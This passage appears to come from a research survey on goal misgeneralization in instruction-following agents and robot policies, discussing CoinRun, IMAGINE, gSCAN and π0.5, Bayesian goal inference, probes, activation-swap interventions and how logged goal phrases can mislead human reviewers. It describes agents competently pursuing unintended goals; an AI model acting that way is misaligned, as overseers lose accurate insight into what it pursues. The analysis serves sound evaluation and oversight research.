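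Even a policy that satisfies all three premises may not pursue what the phrase describes. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim is about what a mind can think. A policy might represent "red square" correctly and still act on something else, for example because a strong vision-only prior outweighs the words. The argument must therefore also assume that the policy acts on what the words mean.

### Losing the skill or changing the goal

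An agent that does badly in a new situation may have lost its skill, or it may remain competent but appear to pursue a different goal from the one intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the first a capability generalization failure and the second goal misgeneralization. They trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before.

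*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that shows both kinds of failure. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, moving capably around obstacles while accumulating negative rewards. When they instead flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map.

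Langosco and colleagues turn the distinction into a formula. They compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. Either the path comes from an agent that pursues some reward R, or it comes from a "device", a fixed rule d with no goal:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R),  p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).

Each η measures how plausible a reward or a device is before anyone sees the path. If the agent earns little reward on the test and p_agt is higher than p_dev on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world where any accessible cell could be the goal, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a probability above 0.999 of being an agent, while one that got stuck after its starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, so with a robot arm people have to judge by eye which explanation fits better.

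Shah and colleagues add the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally count a model as capable if it can be tuned to do the task quickly compared with learning it from scratch. Otherwise, they treat the failure as one of capability, even if the model's behavior looks purposeful.

Whether a failure comes from limited capability or goal misgeneralization affects what would help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that better planning can reduce capability failures but make goal misgeneralization worse, because the policy pursues the wrong goal more competently. If a robot arm defaults to the bowl when the instruction names a plate, a steadier grip would make it put the wrong object in place more often.

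### Four candidates for the goal

If the phrase alone doesn't settle what the agent is pursuing, the goal might be the ordinary meaning of the phrase, whatever the agent's learned reward function accepts, or whatever its behaviour brings about across varied scenes. The agent may also have no determinate goal. The table shows how these candidates apply to four familiar cases.

| Phrase | Ordinary meaning | What the reward function accepts | What the behaviour brings about | Case for no determinate goal |
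|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Grow red lamp" (IMAGINE) | A red lamp gets bigger | Not reported | Food or water ends up at furniture | Fairly strong |
| "Yellow square" (gSCAN baseline) | The agent reaches the yellow square | No reward function | The right object in some training runs, unrecorded objects in others | Can't be assessed |
| "Walk to a blue square", with the square to the south-west (gSCAN) | The agent reaches the blue square | No reward function | Often the right row or column, never the right cell | Weak |
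| Plate on the cabinet (π0.5) | The plate is on the cabinet | No reward function | The bowl is on the cabinet | Weak |

The ordinary meaning of the goal words is a sensible guide to what the agent intends for the south-west target. The network attended to the correct cell and the agent set off in one of the two right directions, but it had no way to combine the two directions. For the plate, the ordinary meaning gives the wrong answer. For "yellow square", it can't give a single answer, because networks with the same design and demonstrations differed greatly from run to run, and the phrase doesn't show whether a given run learned to combine the two words.

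Chen and colleagues found more direct evidence that the words of an instruction don't determine the goal. They kept the instruction and the scene the same but replaced the internal state π0.5 uses to choose movements with one from a different task. The arm finished nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of the 200 controls. It never completed the other task, and the internal state contained visual information as well as language, so the result shows a change of direction more than a complete change of goal.

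Defining the agent's intention by its learned reward function rather than its behaviour has the advantage of allowing for mistakes. Before IMAGINE practised growing plants, its policy took them food as often as water, but its reward function was positive only when the plant grew. We can therefore describe the agent as trying to grow the plant but using the wrong method half the time. Its behaviour alone would suggest the odd goal of taking the plant either food or water.

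This candidate is hard to apply to "grow red lamp" because Colas and colleagues did not report what the reward function returned. If the function wrongly accepts a lamp with water beside it, the agent has an achievable goal that the phrase doesn't describe.

The mistake would then lie in the training objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralization, in which the agent learns the wrong goal even though the training objective is right. Both can occur in IMAGINE, because the reward function can reward the wrong outcome for a phrase and the policy can fail to follow the reward function.

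Colas and colleagues suggest training several reward functions and comparing their outputs, but leave this for future work. They expect the outputs to agree for meaningful goals and perhaps to differ for meaningless ones, which the agent could then filter out. Agreement would show that training had consistently led to one interpretation of the phrase, but that interpretation could still be wrong.

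The part of an agent that evaluates outcomes may also give high scores to something other than what the agent pursues. The CoinRun agent had a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave the highest values to positions near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When they made the wall permeable, an agent pursuing what its critic rated highest would have stayed there, but this one passed through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. A critic isn't a reward function, but the result is a reason not to infer an agent's goal from whichever part of it assigns the scores.

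The remaining evidence is behaviour across varied scenes, which is available for every agent and gives the most convincing answer for the plate. Relying on it is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. One treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it would do if it had certain beliefs and desires, and keeps the description if it predicts well. Shah and colleagues say this idea inspired their own definition, under which behaviour is consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the task well, even if the model has no internal representation of the goal.

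As a description of the agent's goal, "put the bowl on the cabinet" predicts the grasp, the path and the release, while "put the plate on the cabinet" predicts only where the arm finishes. But a single trial also fits other descriptions, such as "do what this scene usually calls for" or "do the trained task with the most similar wording". These predict different behavior in other scenes, so the bowl description needs to be tested in varied scenes to be of much use.

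Whether the plate example counts as goal misgeneralization depends on the definition. It fits Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the behaviour is competent and the goal is wrong. Shah and colleagues would also want evidence that π0.5 could put the plate there with little extra tuning. Fang and colleagues found that removing the trained task's object doubled the rate at which policies completed some other requests. Policies therefore often have the necessary skill, but this doesn't show that π0.5 has it for the plate.

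Behaviour is a poor guide to what the agent intends for the south-west target. The agent often stopped in the target's row or column. If its goal is whatever it regularly brings about, then stopping there was its goal and it made no mistake. Under the formula above, a direct walk west to an empty cell might even count as goal-directed movement towards that cell.

Saul Kripke raised a similar difficulty about following rules in 1982. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke argues that we can't identify the function they mean with the one they are disposed to compute, because people are also disposed to make errors, and every error would then count as a correct answer to some other question. Researchers can run a network on the new case and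 see what it does, but they still have to decide whether the result is a success at a strange goal or a failure at an ordinary one. For the south-west target, the evidence from attention favours failure.

Impossible goals cause a different problem. No behaviour can make the lamp bigger, so a description based on results can never include that goal. An agent trying to grow the lamp and an agent simply delivering water to it would get the same description. Asking whether the agent performs as well as possible does not help either, because when every action scores zero, every policy is optimal. Shah and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a non-trivial task.

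Colas and colleagues count taking supplies to furniture as an "interesting interaction", a category for behaviour that a person could interpret as goal-directed. They say that watering a lamp feels goal-directed even though it doesn't work. The count is a reasonable measure of exploration, but it doesn't test whether the observer's interpretation is correct.

A lack of records about what an agent did isn't evidence that it had no determinate goal. Nobody reported which objects the gSCAN baseline approached when it failed on "yellow square", but its choices may have been regular. The standard policy that Glossop and colleagues used for comparison is better evidence of indeterminacy, because it often wavered between several plausible actions.

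An agent's goal can also lie between two simple descriptions. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. The training episodes were so short that monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, once most of the monsters were gone, the agent still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Its behaviour fell somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters".

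The words "grow red lamp" may not reveal what the agent intends. Three intentions would each explain some of the recorded behaviour: making the lamp grow, taking a supply to whatever red thing is nearby, and taking a supply to any object. Nothing in training required the agent to distinguish them.

The best default is to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour across varied scenes, allowing for what it is unable to do. The ordinary meaning of the goal phrase is a hypothesis to compare with that behaviour. A reward function, if there is one, mainly helps distinguish a wrong method from a wrong goal.

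### Doubts about "red circle"

Suppose an agent fails on "red square" but goes to the red circle every time it is told to. The philosopher Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint (1982) gives a reason to hesitate before concluding that the agent understands "red circle" and has trouble only with the new phrase. According to the constraint, someone who can think that a thing has one property must also have the concepts needed to think that it has any other property they have a conception of.

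In the toy world, an agent that combined "red" with "circle" and understood "square" from "blue square" would have what it needs for "red square". If the agent lacks this, it may be wrong to describe its trained behaviour as combining "red" with "circle". It may have learned a single response to a two-word signal.

How much one failure shows about an agent depends on how strong Evans's generality constraint is. Some philosophers apply it to every grammatical sentence, including absurd ones such as "Caesar is a prime number", but Evans restricted it. *The generality of particular thought* argues against a strong version and for a weaker one. If only a weaker version holds, an agent that fails on one phrase might still deserve credit for understanding the phrases it handles.

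The constraint also concerns the agent's concepts, which its performance doesn't always show. The policy described earlier, which gives one point per matching word and subtracts 1.5 points from every red square, uses "red" the same way in every phrase. It fails on "red square" because of the deduction, which is separate from its use of the word. Like Kripke's quaddition, it follows the ordinary rule on all the trained phrases and departs from it at the first new one, but its reading of "red circle" is sound.

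A lookup policy fails on the same phrase because its "red" in "red circle" is unrelated to its "red" in "red triangle", and that problem affects "red circle" too. Failure on an untrained phrase therefore casts doubt on trained phrases only if it comes from how the agent represents the words.

The published experiments contain likely examples of each. The gSCAN baseline could use the phrase "red square" once it had practised walking to red squares, so its earlier failure is little evidence against its reading of "red circle". Spilsbury and Ilin's BabyAI module that matched words to whole objects is more suspect, because it had no separate representation of colour to link to "blue". The agents that Lin and colleagues trained only on pairs of words are also suspect, because they did badly on "black" by itself.

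Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. If we exclude trials in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time (102 trials). The agent received no goal phrase, but an observer who described its trained goal as "the yellow line" would have been right in every training maze, even though the object's colour turned out to affect the agent's choice much more than its shape did.

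The same could be true of "red circle". As long as the scenes resemble those from training, the phrase still predicts where the agent will go, and for many purposes this is enough. But predictions that depend on each word affecting the agent's behavior separately become doubtful, such as what the agent will do when the only choices are a red square and a blue circle.

### People misread new combinations too

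One objection is that this standard is too strict, because people also get new combinations wrong, and nobody concludes that their words reveal nothing about what they intend. *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (Lake, Linzen and Baroni, 2019) gives some figures on how people handle new combinations.

Thirty people learned a miniature language of seven made-up words and answered each instruction with a row of coloured circles. Four words each stood for a colour, and the other three were functions. In one version of the language, "dax" meant red, "dax fep" meant three red circles, "wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green, and "kiki" swapped whatever stood on either side of it. People saw two examples of each function. The colour word "zup" appeared only by itself during study, and every test instruction used it in a new combination.

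People gave exactly the right answer 84.3 percent of the time on single functions and 76.0 percent when they had to combine functions. They were right 72.5 percent of the time on instructions longer than any they had studied. These figures leave out participants who missed attention checks and stages in which someone hadn't learned the study examples. With nobody excluded, accuracy on single functions was 72.0 percent. The best recurrent network of the time, trained on the same 14 study instructions, got 2.5 percent.

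Attentive adults with the answer key in front of them misread about a fifth of new combinations, a higher error rate than the later transformers have on gSCAN's "yellow square". The objection is correct that an occasional failure doesn't break the link between words and intent.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. In 24.4 percent of the human errors, people translated the instruction one word at a time, giving each colour word its usual colour and treating the function word as if it stood for a colour too. In 23.3 percent of the errors on "kiki" instructions, people joined the two parts in the original order instead of reversing them. These errors were partial compliance, since people kept the meanings of the familiar colour words and misapplied only the harder word. An onlooker who knew the words would still have predicted most of the answer. By contrast, when π0.5 put the bowl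 on the cabinet, it failed to follow the word that named the object.

People's errors and π0.5's fallbacks are both regular, but people's regularities come from assumptions that support the premise about word meanings. In a further experiment, Lake and colleagues asked people to guess the meanings of invented instructions such as "fep" and "fep wif" without any examples. Seventeen of 29 gave every word its own colour and kept the colours in word order, and 23 of 29 gave each word a consistent meaning in every phrase. Lake and colleagues argue that these assumptions help people generalize, because someone who treated each instruction as an unanalysable whole would have no basis for interpreting a new one.

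People apply their assumptions flexibly. When "dax" meant red and the only available colours were red and blue, 18 of 22 people guessed that "zup" was a single blue circle. They were less likely to avoid red when other examples counted against the assumption that different words have different meanings, or when they had more colours to choose from.

This gives us a reason to trust people's words, but that reason doesn't automatically extend to a policy. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the networks, which started from scratch, because the adults had a lifetime of experience with language. The tests also used rows of colours rather than goals in a scene, so they don't show whether people act on what they understand.

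The gap is not permanent either. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) reports a network that beat the human score on one of these tasks within a year. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) describes a method that Lake and Baroni published in 2023 to model human-like generalization on similar tasks. The method uses meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning problems to make it better at new ones. A policy that passed comparable tests on its own kinds of goal phrase would deserve the same trust.

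### Approving goals in words

Some agents state their goals before acting, as IMAGINE does to its partner. If the partner could also approve or reject each goal phrase, this would be a simple form of oversight. Other agents might only log their goals for people to read afterwards.

A reviewer who approves a phrase isn't necessarily approving the behaviour that follows. Suppose a kitchen robot has often practised putting a metal bowl in various places and then submits the new goal "put the plate in the microwave". The reviewer approves it, and the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave. A reviewer can also reject a phrase that would have led to harmless behaviour. If a robot with more practice on plates submits "put the metal bowl in the microwave", the reviewer rejects it, although the robot would have picked up a plate. Neither case involves deception, because the log contains exactly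 the phrase that the policy received.

A reviewer might well approve an impossible goal such as "grow red lamp", reasoning that lamps don't grow and so nothing can come of it. That would be harmless in IMAGINE's world, but a household robot with the same habits as IMAGINE's agent might try to grow an electric lamp by pouring water over it.

An audit can miss failures on new phrases when most of the logged goals are familiar. Suppose that 95 of every 100 logged goals are trained phrases, and the behaviour matches the words in 98 percent of them. The other five are new combinations, and the behaviour matches in only 10 percent, about the rate at which π0.5 followed requests that conflicted with familiar behaviour in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The overall match is then 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 10 = 93.6 percent. The log looks reliable even though the agent fails to do what a new phrase describes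 nine times out of ten.

A log can also make an agent look more varied than it is. A strict lookup policy with ten routines can do only ten things, even if it logs a thousand different phrases, and reading more of the log wouldn't reveal that limit.

A written goal is more useful to a reviewer when it is closer to what drives the agent's actions. For example, the BabyAI agent of Cohen and colleagues is driven by formulas that a reviewer can check for missing words before the agent moves. Most policies have no such intermediate step. With these policies, the wording of the goal is informative to the extent that the agent has already handled the same kind of combination correctly in scenes where a misreading would have been visible.

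## How to find out which goal a policy is pursuing

Besides the goal phrase, researchers can look at where the agent goes, what its learned reward function accepts (if it has one), and the internal states it uses to compute its movements.

### Scenes that separate the candidate goals

Suppose the phrase is "red square" and the scene contains a red square, a red circle and a blue square. On trained phrases in similar scenes, the agent reaches its target 90 percent of the time and divides its errors evenly between the other two objects. In this trial, it goes to the red circle. The probability of this is 0.9 if its goal is the red circle and 0.05 if its goal is the red square, so the likelihood ratio is 18 to 1 in favour of the red circle.

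This isn't the same as saying that the odds on "red circle" are 18 to 1, because the answer also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. By Bayes' rule,

P(g | x) ∝ P(x | g) P(g),

where g is a candidate goal and x is the object the agent approached. An observer who trusts the phrase might start with a probability of 90 percent for "red square" and 5 percent for each alternative.

| Candidate goal | Before the test (%) | After one approach to the red circle (%) | After two (%) |
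|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 90 | 48.6 | 5.2 |
| Red circle | 5 | 48.6 | 94.5 |
| Blue square | 5 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

An agent's second approach to an object is as strong evidence of its goal as the first only if the agent's errors are independent. A network that makes an error on one layout will probably repeat it on the same layout, so the experimenter should move the objects between trials.

The ratio also assumes that errors are spread evenly across the other objects. If the red circle is always closest to the agent and every error ends there, the probability of reaching it by mistake is 0.1 and the ratio falls to 9 to 1. Testing the policy on trained phrases in the same scenes would show whether its errors are concentrated on one object.

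Another candidate is "any red object", the goal of an agent that ignores "square". Suppose such an agent goes to each of the two red objects 45 percent of the time. One approach to the red circle favours "red circle" over "any red object" by only 2 to 1, and five in a row favour it by 32 to 1. A single approach to the red square favours "any red object" over "red circle" by 9 to 1. A few trials can therefore show that the agent isn't following the whole phrase, but distinguishing familiar-goal fallback from partial compliance takes more trials.

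With a robot arm, someone first has to decide which goal a movement belongs to. Chen and colleagues tried automating this for LIBERO's Goal suite by matching the paths of the arm and objects in each trial to the closest recorded demonstration. In 87 of 99 trials that a person had labelled as a trained task, the closest demonstration came from that task. But the nearest match is always a trained task, even when the arm is doing something new or incoherent. Such a method needs a cut-off beyond which it reports no match, or it will overstate how often a policy falls back on familiar goals.

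### Inferring a goal from part of a route

The calculation above is a small case of a method from cognitive science. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) model how an agent that tends to act rationally would pursue each goal, then invert the model to infer the goal from the agent's actions. They used this method in a simple simulated world to infer an agent's goal and predict its actions in new situations. Their later paper, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), develops the method into a general account of how people infer the mental states behind actions.

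*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) shows how to use ordinary planning software to infer an agent's goal from its actions. For each candidate goal, the planner finds the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions and the most efficient plan that doesn't. The difference in efficiency determines how probable the actions are under that goal.

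For example, suppose the red square is four cells north of the agent, the red circle is four cells east, and the agent takes two steps east. The shortest route to the red circle takes four steps if it starts with those two moves and six if it doesn't. The shortest route to the red square takes eight steps if it starts with them and four if it doesn't. The moves therefore suggest that the agent is heading for the circle, even before it reaches either object.

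Ramírez and Geffner's method could make use of trials in which an agent stops short, which a success rate counts only as failures. However, it assumes that actions have predictable effects and that both agent and observer know the starting scene. It also assumes that the agent tends to choose efficient routes, which a learned policy may be unable to do. When the target was to the south-west, gSCAN agents often walked all the way west and then failed to turn. An object due west would explain the walk equally well and the stop better, so an observer who didn't know about this weakness would infer the wrong goal.

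*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) allows for a policy's limited competence by comparing the policy with a set of models. For a given goal, the set contains a model for every attainable level of success, and each model is as random as that level permits. The measure is how much better the best-fitting model predicts the policy's choices than uniform guessing does.

Suppose an agent in the three-object scene goes to the red circle 90 percent of the time and to each of the other objects 5 percent of the time. Its goal-directedness towards the red circle is 1.02 bits per choice, out of a possible 1.58. Its goal-directedness towards the red square is 0.35 bits, even though it rarely goes there, because avoiding an object also makes behaviour more predictable. The paper acknowledges that one might prefer to give such a policy a negative score. Anyone using the measure on an agent like the gSCAN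 baseline, which reached red squares less often than chance, would need to report whether the agent was seeking or avoiding the object.

An agent's behaviour also may not show whether its goal or its belief is wrong. An agent that goes to the red circle because it mistakes it for a square may be pursuing exactly what the phrase describes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this problem for language models that navigate grids. It decodes a map of the grid from the internal activations of one such model, GPT-OSS-20B, and then judges the model's moves by that map instead of the real one. The toy world allows a simpler check. If the agent reliably tells circles from squares when given trained phrases such as "red circle" and "blue square", misperception is an unlikely explanation.

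### When the reward function agrees with the policy

When an IMAGINE agent sets itself a new goal, a reward of 1 is not independent evidence that the policy pursued that goal, because the policy and the reward function both receive the phrase through the same language encoder. If the encoder gives "grasp red tree" nearly the same numbers as "grasp red cactus", the policy may grasp the cactus and the reward function may count this as success.

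Agreement between the policy and the reward function is stronger evidence that both are right when their errors are independent. Suppose each misreads 20 percent of new phrases. With independent errors, both are right on 64 percent of phrases and both are wrong on 4 percent. Even if they choose the same wrong meaning whenever both are wrong, they are right on 94 percent of the phrases they agree on (0.64 / 0.68). If all their errors come from a shared encoder, they agree on every phrase and are still right on only 80 percent.

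Training strengthens the connection further, because the agent's policy learns from the reward function and with practice comes to do whatever that function accepts. Agreement between the two on a well-practised goal therefore mostly shows that the training worked. It is reasonable evidence that the agent is pursuing the outcome it rewards itself for, but weak evidence that this outcome is what the words mean.

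Disagreement between the two networks is more informative than agreement. Both receive the same encoding of a phrase, so if they treat the phrase differently, the difference must arise after the encoder. For example, when the agent took food to plants, it received no reward, which showed that the mistake was in how the policy pursued the goal.

A researcher could also test the reward function without the policy, using scenes that separate the candidate goals. For "grow red lamp", one scene would have water beside a lamp of unchanged size, and another would have a lamp that had grown. No agent can make the lamp grow, but the reward function takes lists of numbers as input, so the researcher can write a larger size into the list. The function would be checking for growth if it accepted only the second scene, and rewarding the delivery of water if it accepted the first. The researcher would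 need to interpret the result for the second scene with some caution, because the function never encountered a growing lamp in training.

This test is still needed despite the published scores for IMAGINE's reward function. Colas and colleagues tracked the function's accuracy on new phrases using episodes collected by a different, already trained policy, and they warn that the scores may not reflect its accuracy during the agent's own training. An agent that makes unusual mistakes will produce unusual scenes, where a misjudged reward does the most harm.

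Giving a second reward function its own encoder would remove one source of shared error, though both functions would still learn from the same descriptions. This doesn't apply to most of the robot policies covered here, which learned by imitating demonstrations and have no learned reward function.

### Reading a goal from internal states

A policy's internal activations may contain information about its goal before the robot moves. Researchers usually extract this information with a linear probe, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of the activations, using learned weights. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) fits such probes to π0.5's activations, layer by layer, to monitor the robot while it works.

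A researcher could build a probe for goals by recording activations while the policy carries out trained phrases and labeling them with the task. This would be risky for new combinations, because the probe could only output trained goals. Given "red square", it would output "blue square", "red circle" or another trained phrase, even if the policy had combined the words correctly. The probe would then make the policy look like a lookup policy.

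The readout by Chen and colleagues, in which the task π0.5 had switched to ranked first in 34 of 45 trials (against 22 by wording alone), has a milder form of this limitation. They ranked only the ten trained instructions, by how close each one's internal state was to that of the new phrase in the same scene. The measure was cosine distance,

d(x, y) = 1 − φ(x)·φ(y),

where φ(x) is the state for a given picture and instruction x, scaled to length 1.

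A person had already labelled all 45 trials as familiar tasks, so the readout explains known switches but doesn't show how often they occur. The ranking would also have given a top-ranked candidate for a phrase that π0.5 had followed correctly.

The comparison works only when the camera image stays the same. When the states came from a mix of scenes, the performed task ranked first in 7 of 45 trials, not much better than the four or five expected by chance. The image presumably accounts for so much of the state that it obscures the differences between instructions.

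Similar internal states don't always produce similar behaviour. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared the internal states of GR00T N1.7 before and after reversing direction words, such as changing "left" to "right". The reversal had some of the largest effects on the model's actions of any change they tried, but the overall arrangement of its internal states stayed comparatively stable. They did not clearly find this mismatch in π0.5. For a policy like GR00T, a ranking based on the similarity of internal states could miss the part of the phrase that most affects its actions.

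Readouts also can't show that the policy uses the information they decode. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that a linear probe identifies what can be decoded, but showing that it affects behaviour requires an intervention.

### Replacing the internal state

In an intervention, researchers change an internal state while keeping other things fixed, then measure what the policy does. Chen and colleagues ran their state-swapping test on π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. During one task, they inserted a state computed from another task's instruction and opening picture. They tried all 50 pairs of Object tasks in which the other task's object was also on the table, four times each.

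| Result | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm ended nearer the other task's object | 109 of 200 | 121 of 200 |
| The same, in controls | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Arm completed the other task | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Arm completed the original task | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| The same, in controls | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Task pairs redirected in all four trials | 25 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Task pairs redirected in none | 21 of 50 | 19 of 50 |

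For every pair, the arm moved further towards the other task's object than it did in the controls. But the state came from a single frozen picture, so the arm lost much of its view of the scene as it moved. This could explain why it never completed the other task. It also makes the drop from 200 completions to none on the original task poor evidence of a new goal.

The frozen picture also makes it unclear whether the words or the image redirected the arm. In another test on the 45 switched trials, Chen and colleagues kept the current picture and, for a single decision, replaced only the part of the state that depended on the instruction. They compared the resulting change in the planned movement with expert demonstrations. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the match was 0.44 for the task whose state they inserted and averaged 0.18 for the other tasks. The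 instruction therefore steers the plan, at least for one decision.

A variation on this test checks for fallback more directly. If π0.5 was already treating the new phrase as the task it performed, inserting that task's state should change little. Chen and colleagues found that it brought the planned movement only 0.002 units closer to that task's demonstration, while inserting the original task's state brought it 0.018 units closer to the original demonstration. For "red square", the equivalent test would insert the state for "red circle" in the same scene. If the plan hardly changed, while the state for "blue square" changed it a lot, this would suggest that the agent had been treating "red square" as "red circle".

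A strong response to the instruction does not show that a policy understands it, however. Chen and colleagues tested three policies for the UR5e robot arm on recorded images, replacing either the instruction part or the image part of the state. In all three policies, replacing the instruction part redirected the predicted movement in about three quarters of 48 pairs, and replacing the image part did so in about a fifth. This test alone would not have distinguished the policy trained on a single layout, which succeeded in 1 of 50 trials with objects in new positions, from the two trained on four layouts, which usually succeeded.

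Wulff and Cangelosi are explicit about a similar limit. They changed the instructions in five ways: replacing a word with a synonym or a more general term, reversing a direction, naming an object absent from the scene, or deleting the instruction. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time. The effect of a layer ℓ is

M(aₗ ← original) − M(aₗ changed),

where aₗ is the layer's activation and M is the error between the predicted movement and the one in the original demonstration. If restoring a layer reduces the error a lot, the layer carries information about the instruction that affects the movement.

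Both π0.5 and GR00T reacted strongly to an empty instruction and especially to reversed directions, but fairly weakly to instructions that named absent objects. That weak reaction would be expected from a policy that continues with the scene's usual task. The demonstrations came from LIBERO's Long suite, where the scene usually identifies the task. But M always compares the movement with the original demonstration. When "left plate" becomes "right plate", a policy gets a large error whether it correctly turns towards the right plate or is merely disrupted by the new wording. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore conclude that their method shows whether and where language affects the action, but not whether the policy interprets the language correctly.

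Yin and Zhang studied why policies fail on paraphrases of trained instructions, using VLA-Adapter, a VLA in which a language model feeds a separate action policy. They replaced the language model's output for the paraphrase with its output for the original wording, just before the action policy's last block. Success rose from 60 to 96 percent. This shows only that the difference between the two outputs caused most of the failures. Yin and Zhang take it as proof that the correct task had survived inside the model, but the replacement supplied the correct output from outside.

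Another of their experiments gives more convincing evidence that a policy can represent a goal correctly and still fail to act on it. They used eight tasks to find 32 directions in the language model's output that consistently separated paraphrases from original instructions. When they removed those directions while the policy worked on two other tasks, success rose from 55 to 90 percent in 20 trials. The removal didn't supply the right answer, so the information about the task must have been there already. A readout alone would miss the failure to act on that information.

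Researchers can also change a robot's movements by adjusting the policy's internal state, without retraining. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) does this with directions inside VLAs that correspond to ideas such as speed and direction of motion. Finding a direction for "red" that has the same effect in "red circle" and "red square" would come much closer to showing that a word keeps its meaning in a new combination.

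### What to report for a new phrase

For each new phrase, a test report should show how often the policy pursued each candidate goal. The table gives invented results for two policies, each told 100 times to go to the red square.

| What the agent did | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the red square | 40 | 40 |
| Headed for the red square but didn't reach it | 45 | 2 |
| Went to the red circle | 5 | 52 |
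| Went to the blue square | 4 | 3 |
| Showed no clear goal | 6 | 3 |

Policies A and B both have a success rate of 40 percent. Policy A nearly always pursues the goal that the phrase describes, so it needs better execution. Policy B pursues the red circle more often than the red square, so better execution wouldn't help.

To interpret the counts, readers also need to know what the training data contained. The report should state which training phrases included "red" and "square", and whether red squares were ever a target under another description. It should also list the objects in each test scene and show where the same policy goes in those scenes when given trained phrases, paraphrases of them, and no instruction.

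Researchers should define the categories before looking at the results and include one for "no clear goal". If people assign the labels, a second person should independently label some of the trials. When Chen and colleagues did this, the two people agreed on whether the behaviour was familiar in 91 percent of trials, but they chose the same one of seven detailed labels in only 73.5 percent. Labels that distinguish many goals may therefore be less reliable than labels that distinguish a few, so a report should give the agreement rate for the labels it uses.

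Results from small samples should include error ranges. If a robot goes to the wrong object in 5 of 10 trials, the 95 percent interval runs from about 24 to 76 percent. With 52 of 100 trials, as for policy B, it runs from 42 to 62 percent. These ranges cover only the variation between trials of one trained network. Training runs can also differ widely, as they did on gSCAN's yellow squares, so the report should give the distribution of goals for each of several runs. An average could suggest that every network follows the phrase half the time when half of them always follow it and the rest never do.
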